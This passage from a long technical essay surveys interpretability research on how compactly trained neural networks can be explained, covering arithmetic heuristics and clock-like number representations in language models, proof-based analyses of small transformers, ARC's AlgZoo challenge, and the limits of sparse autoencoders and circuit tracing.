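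Many of these neurons respond to a recognisable pattern. One is active in subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more likely. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the answer leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. For 226 − 68, many small contributions add up to make 158 the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". For each of the four operations, an automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to at least one type of rule.

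The 96% figure is for all the important parts together, so it doesn't show how much the rules explain. The evidence for the rules comes from disabling neurons. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled every neuron of one type, accuracy on problems that fitted that type's rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It fell less on other problems. In Pythia 6.9B, disabling 25 neurons in each layer whose rules fitted a problem brought accuracy close to zero, even early in training. The model therefore seems to have relied on such rules throughout training, without first learning some other method.

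But the rules describe the neurons only loosely. A neuron could count as following a rule when the problems that activated it most overlapped by little more than 60% with the problems the rule covers. The list of rules also predicts the model's mistakes poorly. Problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right. The main difference was that the neurons favoured the correct answer slightly less on the problems it got wrong. To derive the model's accuracy, one would need to know how strongly each neuron contributes as well as which rule it follows.

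Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in similar models. They studied the addition of numbers below 100 in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In these models, nine quantities capture most of what matters about a number *a* for addition: *a* itself, and

cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each pair of cosine and sine acts like the hand of a clock that goes round once every *T* numbers. The hand for *T* = 10 gives the last digit. Adding 5 to 7 turns this hand five steps from 7 to 2, the last digit of 12. The hand for *T* = 100 and the value of *a* show roughly how large the answer is.

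When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with values calculated from such quantities, the neurons kept about 75% of their performance. They did not determine exactly how the model combines the hands for *a* and *b* into the hand for *a* + *b*. They suspect that it uses identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, though this may be only one of several methods. The nine quantities were also worse at capturing what the models use for some other tasks, including division and multiplying by 1.5.

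The two findings may be partly compatible. A neuron that responds to one position of the hand for *T* = 10 will be active for every answer that ends in a particular digit. Studied alone, it looks like a special-purpose rule, even though it is part of a more general method. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) similarly suggests, from a small exploratory analysis, that such neurons may be parts of circuits that each handle one digit. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) points to further evidence of general methods, including components of a 7-billion-weight model that pass on the carry from one column to the next. *Close enough?* (2026) reports that Štefánik and colleagues have since found wave-like representations of numbers across several families of models, and could predict a model's accuracy from how clean the waves were.

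Other work supports the idea of a collection of rules but suggests that a model can use the same collection for problems in different formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. A compact set of neurons was important in all three formats and mostly followed the same types of rule in each. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. An explanation of the model's arithmetic would therefore not need separate rules for each format.

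*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) extends the idea to comparing measurements. It starts from rules that the task suggests, not from individual neurons, and tests which rules best predict a model's behaviour.

Even a large collection of rules is much shorter than the weights that implement it. In GPT-J, a neuron has 4,096 incoming and 4,096 outgoing weights, which take up about 131,000 bits at 16 bits each. A rule such as "answers between 150 and 180" takes about 20 bits to write down. Adding the strength of each contribution would make the description longer, but probably not thousands of times longer. These findings are therefore stronger evidence against an explanation as short as a textbook method than against one that is merely shorter than the network. If most skills need thousands of rules each, however, an explanation of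 everything a large model can do would be far too long for anyone to read.

### Computation without a shortcut

Stephen Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, doubts that there is usually any method to find in a trained network. His argument relies on computational irreducibility, which means there is no quicker way to learn what a process will do than to carry out every step. He thinks training tries many complicated processes and keeps one that happens to give the right results, rather than building an orderly mechanism.

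Wolfram supports this view with systems much simpler than neural networks. One is a row of cells, each in one of three colours. A table with 27 entries gives each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Wolfram searched for a table that would make a pattern starting from a single coloured cell die out after exactly 40 steps. He changed one entry at a time at random and discarded changes that took the lifetime further from 40. Each run found a different table that worked, and the patterns were intricate, with no visible mechanism for stopping at step 40.

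In a related system, each position in a grid follows one of two rules. Wolfram could see how to get the lifetime he wanted by using the second rule at just one well-chosen position, but the random search normally missed this solution and found a complicated one. So even when a task has a short solution, training may find a different one that is much harder to explain. Wolfram compares the result to a wall built from stones that were lying around. The wall's pattern has no explanation except that those stones were available and fitted together. He thinks forcing machine learning to produce something understandable would rule out most of the processes that make it powerful.

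In Wolfram's first example, the computing time is irreducible, but the description is short. The table has 27 entries with three possible colours each, so specifying it takes about 43 bits, and running the pattern for 40 steps confirms the lifetime. By ARC's standards, the lifetime may also need no further explanation, since someone searched for a table with exactly that lifetime, and selection alone can produce a coincidence. Each lifetime task also has only one starting pattern, so success on it involves no generalisation to new inputs. Such generalisation is the main reason to expect a trained network to have a short explanation.

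Wolfram also infers irreducibility largely from how complicated the systems look, which can mislead. For example, nobody would notice the clock hands in GPT-J by looking at a list of its weights. He does accept that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility. The molecules of a gas move in complicated ways, for instance, but its large-scale behaviour is smooth and predictable. He is unsure whether we can learn anything from the pockets in neural networks about how the networks process information.

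ARC's programme depends on there being enough of these pockets. ARC aims to predict averages, as it has already done for random networks, and an average can be predictable even if individual cases are not. For example, there may be no shortcut for finding out how one chess game will end, but there may still be a way to work out how often a program wins when it plays without its queen. If Christiano is right, irreducibility in individual games would not prevent an explanation of the program's results.

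Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, reach a conclusion like Wolfram's by comparing AI to other complex systems. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. People can't fully explain their own decisions either, such as why they chose one parking space over the next. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore think it unlikely that anyone could explain a model that takes up terabytes in a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If this were possible, they argue, the model could probably have been far smaller. They quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved that problem long ago.

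Compressing a terabyte model to a kilobyte would shrink it a billionfold, far more than most of the optimists discussed earlier expect. Describing each of a million neurons in just fifteen words would take roughly 100 megabytes of text. The argument is strong against an explanation that a person could hold in mind, but it doesn't rule out one ten or a thousand times shorter than the weights. Models have also become much smaller for a given level of skill. Li cites the claim that a model with 7 billion weights in 2026 can match one with 70 billion from 2023 on standard tests, which would mean the older model was larger than those skills required.

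The AI Frontiers essay also warns that a short explanation will leave out unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones. The arithmetic errors are an example, because a list of rules didn't show which problems the model would get wrong. This objection is weaker against ARC, whose explanations don't have to be short or readable and could in principle keep every exception.

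Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can identify and then strengthen or suppress without knowing what each neuron does. A description at this level can be short because it leaves out most of the detail, so it may miss unusual cases.

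## Evidence from small networks analysed in full

Nobody has a complete explanation of a large language model, so arguments about how long it would be rely on partial ones. Several groups have instead trained small networks on tasks that can be stated in a sentence, and have tried to explain everything these networks do. The tasks involve no facts about the world, which are the sceptics' main reason to expect long explanations. If trained networks can have explanations much shorter than their weights, such explanations should be easiest to find in networks like these.

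### Finding the largest number

The networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* are trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They are transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with only one layer and one attention head. Each has 8,320 weights, which take up about 266,000 bits. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starting weights. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

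All 151 networks work in much the same way. The attention head gives each number in the sequence about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give the number one below. The network then copies the numbers into its scores for the possible answers in proportion to this attention, so the largest number normally scores highest. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues switched off the part of the attention that depends on position, average accuracy stayed at 99.9%.

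This account takes a few sentences, but nobody can derive the figure of 99.92% from it. To find out how much it implies, Gross and colleagues turned it into proofs. They wrote 102 calculations, which rely on the account to different degrees. Each takes the weights of a network and gives a lower bound on its accuracy, and they proved that the bound holds for any network of this design. They took the number of arithmetic operations in each calculation as the length of the proof.

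The longest proof checks every sequence. A much shorter one uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For any sequence, simpler ones can be made from its largest number, its last number and copies of just one of the others. If the network is right on all of these simpler sequences, it must be right on the original. This leaves a few hundred thousand combinations to check. Still shorter proofs cover two of the three numbers at a time and use the worst case for the other.

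| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left to fill in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Check three numbers at a time | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Check two numbers at a time | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Two at a time, with attention reduced to its main pattern | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |

The last column counts the values that someone would still have to measure after accepting the structure the proof assumes. For the first proof this is about a billion, because a full table has 64 scores for each of 16.8 million sequences. The other proofs leave between about 4,000 and 16,000 values. Understanding the network therefore makes its description far shorter than the table, but still about as long as the list of its 8,320 weights. Much of the remainder probably comes from the copying step, whose effect fills a 64-by-64 grid of numbers. Gross and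 colleagues found no efficient way to summarise that grid and regard this as a gap in their understanding, so a shorter account may exist.

The guarantees also depend on how the worst cases for different parts of a network are combined. Suppose two parts both depend on the largest number in the sequence. Taking the worst case of each part separately allows the largest number to be 10 in one part and 50 in the other, which can't happen. Gross and colleagues reduced this error by moving the average effect of the shared number from one part to the other before taking the worst cases. Without this step, the guarantee of 70.2% falls to 34.9%.

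The account becomes more useful as sequences get longer. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on sequences of five, ten and twenty numbers. Trying every sequence of twenty would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3. The proof that checks three numbers at a time took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%. It left no more values to fill in than it did for sequences of four, although there are 2^96 times as many possible inputs.

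### Small errors that a proof can't ignore

The attention scores come from multiplying several grids of weights. In the product, the pattern of giving more attention to larger numbers is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern. A proof can therefore replace the whole product with this one pattern and lose little, as the last row of the table shows. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks with a more dominant main pattern, though the relationship was loose (*R*² = 0.41 at its clearest).

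Simplifying each grid before multiplying would take even less computation, but each simplification leaves out a small remainder. Gross and colleagues had no short explanation of why these remainders don't reinforce one another, so they had to assume in the proof that the remainders do. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the guarantee was useless.

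A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but someone who can't rule out that all the signs agree has to allow for 100. If this tenfold overestimate occurs at each of three successive stages, the limit on the error ends up a thousand times too high. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors stay small. If so, a short and nearly correct description of a deep network could still be of little use for proving anything.

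ARC, which funded the project, concluded that provable guarantees won't work for large networks. Gabriel Wu, a visiting researcher there, wrote a heuristic explanation of the same network. It roughly follows the proof that checks three numbers at a time, but approximates the errors instead of allowing for the worst case. ARC reports that its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees. The comparison slightly favours the heuristic method, because a lower limit on accuracy is not meant as a best guess, and an estimate can be too high. It still shows that much of the proofs' shortfall came from requiring certainty rather than from ignorance of how the network works.

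### Adding on a clock

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 59 hours, 40 + 30 = 11. It has been a standard test case since 2023, when Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does it. Like the clock hands in GPT-J, the method places numbers on circles. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a version that adds *a* and *b* in four steps:

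1. The network places *a* at angle *ka* on a circle and *b* at angle *kb*. It does this for a few values of *k*, each a multiple of 2π/59.
2. It averages the two points. Their midpoint lies at angle *k*(*a* + *b*)/2, or directly opposite, and its distance from the centre is |cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2)|.
3. It doubles the angle to *k*(*a* + *b*), which gives the same result for either of the two directions.
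4. It gives each possible answer *c* the score |cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct.

A layer of 512 neurons does the hard part, which is doubling the angle. Nanda and colleagues did not explain this layer. Later researchers confirmed that it doubles the angle, but only by running it on all 59² = 3,481 pairs of numbers. Yip and colleagues point out that this check amounts to listing the layer's outputs in a table, without any compression.

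They found that almost every neuron works mainly with one value of *k* and has its own angle φ, which shifts its input by φ and its output by almost exactly 2φ. Apart from scaling, the neuron adds max(0, cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)) × cos(*kc* + 2φ) to the score of answer *c*. The angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral with a known value:

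∫ max(0, cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)) cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score from step 4 without the distance factor, which is the same for every neuron. The layer works like someone estimating the area under a curve with narrow rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle.

This is one of the best cases for the view that networks have short explanations. Describing each neuron by its *k*, its angle and its strength takes 1,536 numbers, whereas the two grids of weights on either side of the neurons hold 131,072. Accepting the integral as an approximation shortens the description further, to the few values of *k* and an overall strength for each. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, which used four values of *k*, this approximation was off by only 3% to 5%.

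They could prove much less. Their calculation needs only one pass through the neurons, without trying any inputs, and it shows that the error is at most 48% to 70%, depending on *k*. It uses a limit on how steep the curve can be, which means the curve's height can't change much within a narrow rectangle. But the calculation adds up all the possible discrepancies, even though rectangles crowd together in some places and leave gaps in others, and these effects partly cancel. Yip and colleagues don't know an efficient way to calculate the cancellation, much as Gross and colleagues could not efficiently show that their remainders stay small.

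The account fits many, but not all, of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main *k* on its input and output sides. In another 27, fewer than ten of the 512 neurons were exceptions. They calculated a limit for every value of *k* in the 100 networks without exceptions, which gave 358 cases. The approximation was off by less than 10% in 82% of cases. In those cases, the typical guaranteed limit was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive calculation.

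Even for the network they knew best, the four steps were incomplete. The formula in step 4 explained 86% of the variation in the network's scores, but the same formula without the distance factor explained 98%. This is because neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main *k*. When *a* and *b* lie on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and the main signal almost vanishes. The weaker wave then favours the correct answer. The network gets every sum right, and an account that left out the weaker wave would miss part of the reason.

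### Combining rearrangements

There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another is equivalent to a single rearrangement. Predicting that rearrangement from the first two resembles modular addition but is harder, with 14,400 possible pairs. Two research teams had already explained small networks trained on this task, but they described different algorithms. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to resolve the disagreement by turning explanations into proofs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend using such proofs to test explanations found by other methods, because they favour explanations that are both accurate and simple.

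Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. In the most common case, the network represents the five objects as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space, and every rearrangement moves these points among themselves. A set of neurons covers all 25 ordered pairs of points. When the network combines *x* and *y*, the total score these neurons give a candidate answer *z* depends only on *x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹, where *x*⁻¹ undoes *x*. This expression leaves all five objects in place exactly when *z* is correct. An ideal network of this kind therefore treats all 14,400 pairs alike, so checking one pair is enough to check them all.

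A trained network only approximates the ideal one. The proof starts from a text that labels each neuron with its place in the structure, and a program uses these labels to build the ideal network. The proof then calculates how far the ideal network's score for the right answer exceeds its other scores, and puts an upper bound on how much the trained network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the lead is larger than this bound, the trained network must be right.

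Wu and colleagues' proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks they trained, and guaranteed nothing for about half. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations guaranteed nothing for any network. They caution that this doesn't refute the earlier explanation, which made correct observations about individual neurons, because they may have translated it into a proof too pessimistically.

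Wu and colleagues also repeated the experiments that had supported the earlier explanation, this time on a network to which they knew it could not apply. The experiments changed parts of the network's activity to see whether its behaviour changed as predicted, and the results were in the same direction as before. Such experiments can expose a wrong explanation, but passing them is weak evidence that an explanation is complete. An explanation can therefore look short because it leaves out things the experiments don't test.

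Many of the networks without a guarantee did work differently from the account. In some, the neurons in a set did not share a common direction, and these networks had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution. In others, neurons for some pairs of points were missing. Among the 55 networks with neither fault, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7%. The networks differed in these ways even though all 100 had the same design and task, so a short explanation of how networks solve a task may need additions for each particular network.

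The results are also direct evidence that training favours simple solutions. Networks can represent the rearrangements in several ways, two of which use four-dimensional space. One needs at least 5 points, and so at least 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 10 points and 100 neurons. Earlier researchers had noticed that networks learn the first much more often, but could not explain why, since both have the same number of dimensions. Wu and colleagues found that, across all the representations, networks most often learn those that need the fewest points.

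### AlgZoo's network with ten weights

ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks, in January 2026 to set a stricter test. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform four kinds of task. To pass, someone has to deduce a network's actual accuracy, rather than just guarantee 95%, and either match sampling or reach what ARC calls full understanding. ARC has spent the longest on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

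The smallest network it describes reads two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. It keeps two running values and has ten weights. ARC also built a version by hand that is always right. After this handmade network reads *x*₀ and then *x*₁, its first running value is max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₀) and its second is max(0, *x*₀ − *x*₁). The score for the first position is the first running value minus the second, and the score for the second position is the reverse. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the running values are 2 and 0 and the scores are 2 and −2, so the network picks the first position, which holds the 3.

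In the trained network, the weights have the same signs as in the handmade one but less tidy sizes. Rescaling the running values turns the input weights into exactly +1 and −1 without changing what the network does. The score for the second position minus the score for the first is then

*a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁,

where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive numbers that depend on which running values the network has replaced with zero. If we draw *x*₀ and *x*₁ as the coordinates of a point on a plane, there are six wedge-shaped regions, each with its own *a*₀ and *a*₁. The network is right if the difference is negative when *x*₁ is larger and positive when *x*₀ is larger.

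In four of the regions, knowing which of *a*₀ and *a*₁ is larger is enough to determine the sign of the difference. For example, if both inputs are positive, *x*₁ > *x*₀ and *a*₁ > *a*₀, the difference must be negative. The other two regions contain the line *x*₀ = *x*₁, where the right answer switches from one position to the other. The network switches exactly on that line only if *a*₀ = *a*₁. In the trained network, the two values agree to about one part in 2,048.

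The network's error rate can be calculated from this slight mismatch, which tilts the line along which the network switches by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two regions, or 1/2,048 in total. A full circle is 2π radians, and the inputs come from a normal distribution that favours no direction, so the network should be wrong on about one input in 2π × 2,048 ≈ 13,000. This is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network. The calculation takes a handful of arithmetic operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for the same precision.

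ARC counts the surprise of this explanation as follows:

| What the explanation checks | Bits |
|---|---|
| Whether each of the ten weights is positive or negative | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights linking the running values is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of *a*₀ and *a*₁ is larger, in four regions | 4 |
| That *a*₀ and *a*₁ agree to one part in 2^11, in two regions | 22 |
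| Total | 40 |

The calculation is practically exact, so almost no surprise remains afterwards. The ten weights take up 320 bits at 32 bits each, so the 40-bit explanation is about an eighth as long as the network. More than half of the 40 bits record the two near-equalities. By the same count, a network with half the error rate would need an explanation two bits longer, since both equalities would have to hold to one more binary digit. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, because training probably had to produce these equalities, but it did not measure the optimisation separately. It is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

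### Why checking every region stops working

Checking the regions one by one is feasible for a network with ten weights, but not for a deeper network with exponentially many regions. At each step, the network either keeps each running value or replaces it with zero. With two running values and two steps, there are four such choices and 16 possible combinations, of which only six occur. The 432-weight network has 16 running values and ten steps, so its 160 choices allow up to 2^160 combinations, or about 10^48. Most of these presumably never occur, but checking the rest individually would still take much longer than sampling and use far more bits than the weights hold.

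The method is already inadequate for the next network ARC studied, which finds the second-largest of three numbers. This network has four running values and 32 weights, and is right 98.5% of the time. Its twelve choices allow up to 4,096 combinations, while its weights take up only 1,024 bits. ARC shortened the analysis by using approximate symmetries, which let it use one calculation for several similar regions. It produced two estimates of the accuracy that used different numbers of symmetries, and one took less computation than the other.

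An estimate for one network can be right by luck, so ARC tested its method by adding random noise to the weights many times and averaging the squared error over the resulting networks. The method was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC believes that it more or less fully understands this 32-weight network, though it is less sure than for the one with 10 weights. Its explanation is approximate, whereas the one for the smaller network was exact and easy to find. The analysis also helped to produce a handmade version of the 32-weight network that is right 99.99% of the time.

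### Five of sixteen neurons

For the 432-weight network, ARC looked instead for running values, or neurons, with a recognisable meaning. It found a pair that together keep track of the largest number so far. If we call them *A* and *B*, and the next number in the sequence is *x*, the weights update them approximately as follows:

new *A* = *A* + *B*

new *B* = max(0, *x* − (*A* + *B*)).

*A* holds the largest number before the latest one, and *B* holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds *A*, or zero if it doesn't. For the sequence 3, 5, 4, the pair (*A*, *B*) goes from (0, 3) to (3, 2) to (5, 0). The sum of *A* and *B* is always the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative.

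Three more neurons build on this pair. One holds the largest number so far minus the latest number. The other two hold the same difference, but one leaves out the second-latest number when finding the largest, and the other leaves out the third-latest. These "leave-one-out" maximums are useful for the task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest.

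ARC extended this idea into a handmade network that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained network. So the task has a solution that can be described in a paragraph. But the handmade network needs 22 neurons and therefore 726 weights, while the trained network has only 432 weights and too few neurons to work in the same way. Some of its neurons may have to do several jobs at once, which would help explain why they are hard to interpret. If so, the difficulty comes partly from the network being small, and a larger network might have a simpler explanation relative to its size.

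The account covers 85 of the 432 weights, all of them incoming weights of five neurons. ARC gives several reasons for stopping there. Most of the other eleven neurons have strong connections to many others, which leaves no more small groups to study separately. ARC has also not found which neurons in the trained network correspond to most of those in the handmade one. Every description above is approximate, and the errors matter more as neurons build on one another's outputs. ARC has not been able to use what it knows to estimate the 95.3% adequately.

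These difficulties don't prove that the network lacks a short explanation, because nobody has found an adequate explanation of any length. ARC expects that a solution would have to combine the search for meaningful neurons with the region-by-region method, and that an algorithm would have to do most of the analysis.

### The state of the 432-weight challenge

ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as precisely as sampling does for the same amount of computation. The method has to work on average over noisy copies of the network or, better, over networks trained from different random starts, so an answer that happens to be right for one network doesn't count. ARC supplies five more networks of the same design. It said it would consider success a major research breakthrough.

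Some people have made partial progress in online discussions. Martin Keane found that the network becomes 100% accurate when all inputs except the two largest are set to zero, so the smaller inputs cause its mistakes. He also found that disabling almost any neuron greatly reduces accuracy, which makes it unlikely that most of the network is surplus. He described his account as lengthy and partly hand-waving.

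A commenter on *Returning to ARC* claims to have solved the challenge with a tool called ATLAS. According to an AI-written summary, the tool computes an accuracy of 0.953019 from the weights, identical to the figure from random sampling. The code is private, so others can't check this. The exact match is a reason for doubt, because sampling would normally need more than 100 billion sequences to pin down the accuracy to six decimal places. The tool may have sorted the errors in a set of runs into categories rather than deduced how many there would be. The challenge also requires comparing how much computation the tool and sampling use, and the summary doesn't do this.

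In the same discussion, in August 2026, Christiano treated the problem as open. He wrote that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, that explaining the *AlgZoo* models "would be a huge milestone for us", and that he doubts any other approach to interpretability can handle them. ARC's earlier verdict on the networks with 10 and 32 weights, which sounds milder, was about explanations that people worked out by hand. ARC considers that work a warm-up and wants an algorithm that can find explanations for networks of any size. AIcrowd, ARC's partner in the contest on random networks, likewise calls methods for trained networks "remarkably hard".

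## Evidence from large language models

Nobody can yet fully explain a network with 432 weights, so a complete explanation of a language model with billions is a long way off. But researchers have explained parts of language models, and these partial explanations give some evidence about length. We can replace part of a model with its explanation, measure how much of the model's behaviour remains, and count the numbers the explanation contains.

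### Sparse autoencoders

Most of this work starts from a model's internal activity rather than its weights. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads the list and adds its results to it. If features overlap, as many researchers think, the list combines a few active features from a much larger set of possible ones. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate the active features.

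Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders on Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models. Each one takes a list of numbers *x* and processes it in three steps:

1. It multiplies *x* by a grid of weights, which gives a score for every item in a learned dictionary.
2. It sets a score to zero unless it exceeds that item's threshold. Often only about a hundred scores survive.
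3. Each item has a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as *x*. The autoencoder multiplies the directions by their scores and adds them up to get *x̂*, an approximation of *x*.

Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₀,

where ‖*f*‖₀ is the number of nonzero scores and λ sets how heavily to penalise them. Researchers then look at the passages of text that make an item active and try to name it.

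The result is a short description of the activity at any one token. Identifying 100 active items out of 65,536 takes about 1,100 bits, and recording their scores at 8 bits each takes another 800. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, the original list has 2,304 numbers (*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, 2026), which take up about 37,000 bits at 16 bits each. The description is about 20 times shorter, but it is approximate and useless without the dictionary.

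The dictionary itself contains 302 million numbers, because each of its 65,536 items needs 2,304 numbers for step 1 and another 2,304 for step 3. The dictionary covers one place in a model with 2.6 billion weights.

| Items in the dictionary | Numbers in one dictionary | Layers covered in *Gemma Scope* | Numbers for those layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 75 million | 26 | 2.0 billion |
| 65,536 | 302 million | 26 | 7.9 billion |
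| 1,048,576 | 4.8 billion | 3 | 14.5 billion |

These figures are for the residual stream alone. With 65,536 items per dictionary, a set covering the model's 26 layers is three times as large as the model. Adding a second set for the outputs of the neurons brings the total to 15.7 billion numbers. A single dictionary with a million items is nearly twice the size of the model.

A shorter dictionary might do the same job, since Lieberum and colleagues think many of the items in theirs overlap. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a design that needs fewer numbers because each item's direction is nonzero in only a few fixed positions and because steps 1 and 3 share weights. But even a compact dictionary would be only part of an explanation, because it describes what is active in a layer, not how the model computed it.

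### What the reconstruction loses

To test a dictionary, researchers replace *x* with *x̂*, run the rest of the model, and measure how much its loss rises. In 2024 OpenAI researchers did this with a dictionary of 16 million items for one layer of GPT-4. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the altered GPT-4 performed only as well as the original had after 10% of its training. This comparison overstates the damage in one way, because late in training a model needs a lot of computation to improve slightly. But the dictionary replaced only one layer, and errors would add up if dictionaries replaced them all.

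A more common measure is the share of the variation in *x* that *x̂* reproduces. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that this measure can be badly misleading. In many models, a few numbers in the residual stream become so large that one direction accounts for nearly all the variation. A dictionary that reproduces this direction accurately but misses much of the rest still scores well. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, the paper's dictionaries reproduced 99.96% of the variation but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction.

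The problem also occurs in newer tools, but it is milder. Gemma Scope 2 is Google DeepMind's second set of dictionaries, made for its Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion weights according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). Delisle and Tan found that in these dictionaries, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was about 2.1 times the overall figure.

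Bigger dictionaries reduce the error slowly. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what dictionaries of different sizes leave out. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives their fitted curve as

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × *d*^(−0.317),

where *d* is the number of items. According to this curve, increasing the dictionary from 16,384 items to a million, or 64-fold, reduces the unexplained share only from 31% to 22%. However large the dictionary, 18.6% would remain. That floor is an extrapolation, and it applies to this kind of dictionary, not to every possible explanation.

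Engels and colleagues also found that large and small dictionaries mostly have high error on the same tokens. A linear function of *x* could predict about half of the error, so the dictionaries were missing something systematic. The function has only about 5 million parameters when *x* has 2,304 numbers, but computing it requires all of *x*, so it doesn't shorten the description of any one token. The rest of the error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active items stayed the same. A new dictionary trained on this remaining error reconstructed it poorly, and its items were harder to interpret.

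Variation in activity is also a poor guide to what affects behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a 2026 experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues took the activity associated with a concept and isolated a small component closely tied to the words the model might later produce. This component held about 6–7% of the variation. When they swapped it for the matching component of another concept, that concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped everything else instead, it appeared in only 5%. The missing 20% or 30% of the variation could therefore matter very little for behaviour or a great deal.

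Sparse autoencoders have also disappointed in practice. In 2025 Lewis Smith, who had helped to build Gemma Scope, and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results on practical applications and said they would give this research lower priority. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a comparison in which classifiers built on dictionary items did worse on average than logistic regression, a standard statistical method, whether the data was scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the training data. A second comparison found that dictionaries did worse than simpler methods at both detecting concepts and steering a model's behaviour.

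These failures suggest that dictionary items often do not match the units a model uses. They are little evidence either way on whether networks have short explanations, because a simple classifier can detect a concept without explaining anything else. The fact that an item looks meaningful is only weak evidence that it matches a unit the model uses. In one automated test of how well a description predicts when an item is active, trained dictionaries scored 0.90, and dictionaries whose directions had stayed random scored 0.87.

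### Tracing one answer through a model

An explanation of behaviour also needs to show how one feature leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, introduced a method for this. It builds a replacement model in which a network called a cross-layer transcoder replaces the original model's neurons. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input instead of reproducing its own input. Each feature in the cross-layer transcoder takes input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

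The replacement model built with the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts whose next token the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

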